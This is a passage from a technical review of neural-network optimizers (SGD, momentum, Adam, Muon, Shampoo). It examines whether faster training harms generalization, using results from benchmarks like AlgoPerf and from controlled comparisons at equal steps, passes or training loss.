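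They then compared six optimizers on four tasks with a fixed number of steps, using tens of trials or more for each. Within the error bars, a more general optimizer never did worse than its special cases, whether they measured validation error, test error or the number of steps to a target. On some tasks, such as training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, the choice of optimizer hardly mattered. For a language model, Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target error, and a quarter as many as SGD to match SGD's final result. On ImageNet, they reached 77.1% validation accuracy using Adam with Nesterov momentum and ε = 9,475, about a trillion times the usual value. The best earlier result with momentum and standard image processing was 76.5%.

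This also limits what the 2016 conjecture can mean. Momentum with β = 0 is plain SGD, so if every setting is tuned for test error, momentum can't generalize worse than equally tuned SGD, except through an unlucky search or because the search has to cover one more setting. The conjecture can hold only if the choice of settings is restricted, for example by fixing β at 0.9, fixing the number of steps, or selecting settings by training loss.

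Choi and colleagues did not vary the batch size, so their results say little about how the comparison changes when batches are very large.

### Training speed as a predictor of test error

Other researchers have taken up the idea of judging a model by how fast it trains. The argument is clearest for Bayesian models, which update probabilities as they receive data. The probability such a model assigns to a dataset is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each example after updating on the earlier ones. The negative logarithm of this product is a sum of losses, each measured on an example before the model has trained on it. The sum is small if the model learns quickly, meaning that each example helps it predict the next.

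*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) extends this to neural networks by adding up the batch losses during training. It gives preliminary evidence that a lower sum goes with lower error on new data, based on a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing. *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) uses the sum to choose between network designs without fully training each one. It suggests giving more weight to later passes through the data, because the first few are unstable. The very last passes are of little use alone, because most networks have a training loss near zero by then.

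Choosing an optimizer by training speed is riskier. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) finds that the area under the training curve ranks networks well by their final test error, but cautions that it may not work for comparing optimizers or their settings. An optimizer can lower the loss on the current batch faster without making what the network learns from that batch more useful for the next. Dropout and weight decay also make training speed a less reliable guide to test error, since they slow training but often improve the final model.

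Raising the momentum coefficient β at the same learning rate η raises the effective learning rate, so the training loss may fall sooner for reasons unrelated to how well the network generalizes. After the first pass over the data, the loss can also fall quickly because the network is memorizing the examples.

### Timing optimizers to a validation target

A benchmark can avoid rewarding memorization by timing how long each optimizer takes to reach a target score on held-out data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, which does this on the same hardware for every optimizer. An optimizer that fits the training set quickly but misses the validation target gets no credit on that task.

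In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report the results of the first AlgoPerf competition, which had 18 entries and eight main tasks. Distributed Shampoo, which rescales gradients with whole matrices instead of one number per parameter, won the part of the competition that allowed five tuning trials per task. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a version of Adam with Nesterov momentum. Only one entry reliably reached the most difficult target, which was for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Several others, including the winner and the baseline, reached it in some repetitions and narrowly missed it in the rest.

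Such near misses make the ranking depend on the target. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 entries on nine tasks, requiring each to use one configuration for all of them, apart from the batch size. Schedule-Free AdamW, a form of Adam that needs no learning-rate schedule, came first, and the faster of two versions of Muon came sixth. With every target 12% easier, Muon moved up to first. For the ResNet-50, this meant a target error of 25.3% instead of 22.6%.

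This could reflect a trade-off between speed and quality, with Muon reaching a fairly good model first but struggling to reach a very good one, or it could equally reflect tuning. One configuration has to suit tasks as different as speech recognition and translation, and Kasimbeg and colleagues found that results were highly sensitive to the learning rate and momentum. Easing the targets by the same percentage also shortens training much more on some tasks than on others. With targets 10% easier, the older baseline finished in about 5% of its original time on predicting ad clicks, but in about 75% on language modelling.

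The length of training can also change how optimizers rank. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark of language models in which Wen and colleagues found that Muon did best in shorter runs, while SOAP and Kron, which also rescale gradients with matrices, overtook it in longer ones.

### Muon and SGD at the same training loss

Comparing test errors at equal training loss is the cleanest way to separate speed from generalization. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) comes close to this by comparing Muon and SGD with momentum on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The network trained faster with Muon for the first 80 passes through the data, when the learning rate was high, but SGD with momentum caught up after the learning rate dropped. Both ended with practically the same training loss and a test accuracy of about 91.5%, so Muon's early speed neither harmed nor improved the final classifier.

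In the same work, Muon beat SGD with momentum on language models in both training and validation loss. A model with 1.34 billion parameters, trained on a billion tokens, reached a final validation loss of 3.22 with Muon and 6.22 with SGD with momentum. A loss of 6.22 is equivalent to choosing between about 500 equally likely tokens, so the SGD run had learned very little. Marek and colleagues got much better results from plain SGD at a similar model size, using batches of one sequence and ten times as much text. The gap between Muon and SGD therefore probably reflects unsuitable settings for SGD more than any fixed property of momentum.

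The learning-rate schedule can also change the size of the advantage. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026), a version of Muon reached 94% validation accuracy with a schedule, while SGD and Adam reached 92%. With a fixed learning rate, Muon fell to 90% and SGD to 80%. The average generalization gap was between 4 and 8 points for every optimizer, with or without the schedule, so it would have been a poor predictor of these large differences in accuracy.

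Sharpness was no better a guide to generalization. With a fixed learning rate, Muon's solutions were less than half as sharp as those of SGD and Adam, on a measure that adjusts for the size of the weights. With the learning rate schedule, Muon's solutions were the sharpest of the three but still the most accurate.

In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of optimizer had little effect on which data were easy or hard for language models to predict. They trained models with 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters using six optimizers, including Adam and Muon. Every optimizer had the same starting parameters and data, but its learning rate was tuned separately. The validation losses of any two optimizers differed by nearly the same amount on all parts of the validation data. For the 124-million-parameter models at 2,000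 training steps, the agreement between Adam and each other optimizer, after removing this constant difference, was above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Changing the source of the training data, however, could alter which parts were easy and which were hard.

A better optimizer seems to make a language model learn much the same things faster. If faster optimizers gained their speed by learning superficial patterns, they would probably do relatively worse on some kinds of text. However, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement over groups of tokens, which can hide differences on individual tokens, and they did not test SGD with or without momentum.

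### The verdict depends on what is held fixed

Whether two training methods show a trade-off between speed and generalization can depend on what experimenters hold equal. The table groups the main comparisons by what they held equal. The "faster" method is the one that makes quicker progress per pass over the data or needs fewer steps.

| Held equal | Comparison | Faster method on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
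| Passes over the data | Batches of 4,096 and 128, ResNet-44 (Hoffer and colleagues) | 6.7 points worse |
| Steps | The same two batch sizes, with adjusted settings (Hoffer and colleagues) | 0.2 points better, but no longer faster |
| Training loss, approximately | Full batches with clipping, and SGD (Geiping and colleagues) | about 2 points worse |
| Training loss, approximately | Muon and SGD with momentum, ResNet-20 (*When and Why Muon Wins*) | equal |
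| Number of passes, with learning rate and decay tuned | RMSProp and SGD, VGG (Wilson and colleagues) | 2 points worse |
| Number of passes, with β and ε tuned too | Adaptive methods and SGD, VGG (Choi and colleagues) | nearly equal |

Comparing runs after a fixed number of passes over the data makes sense when computation is limited, and after a fixed number of steps when time is limited but processors are plentiful. Neither comparison isolates generalization, because the runs can end with different training losses. Comparing them at equal training loss does, and there the two rows still differ in test error, so training loss alone doesn't determine it. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) starts from the same puzzle, that networks with the same design and training loss can perform differently on new data.

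The last two rows differ only in how much the experimenters tuned, and the extra tuning removed a two-point difference. Limited tuning also weakens the momentum studies in earlier sections whenever they fix η, β or the number of steps for both methods. Matching the effective learning rate makes such comparisons fairer, and so does tuning η and β for each method, as Jelassi and Li did.
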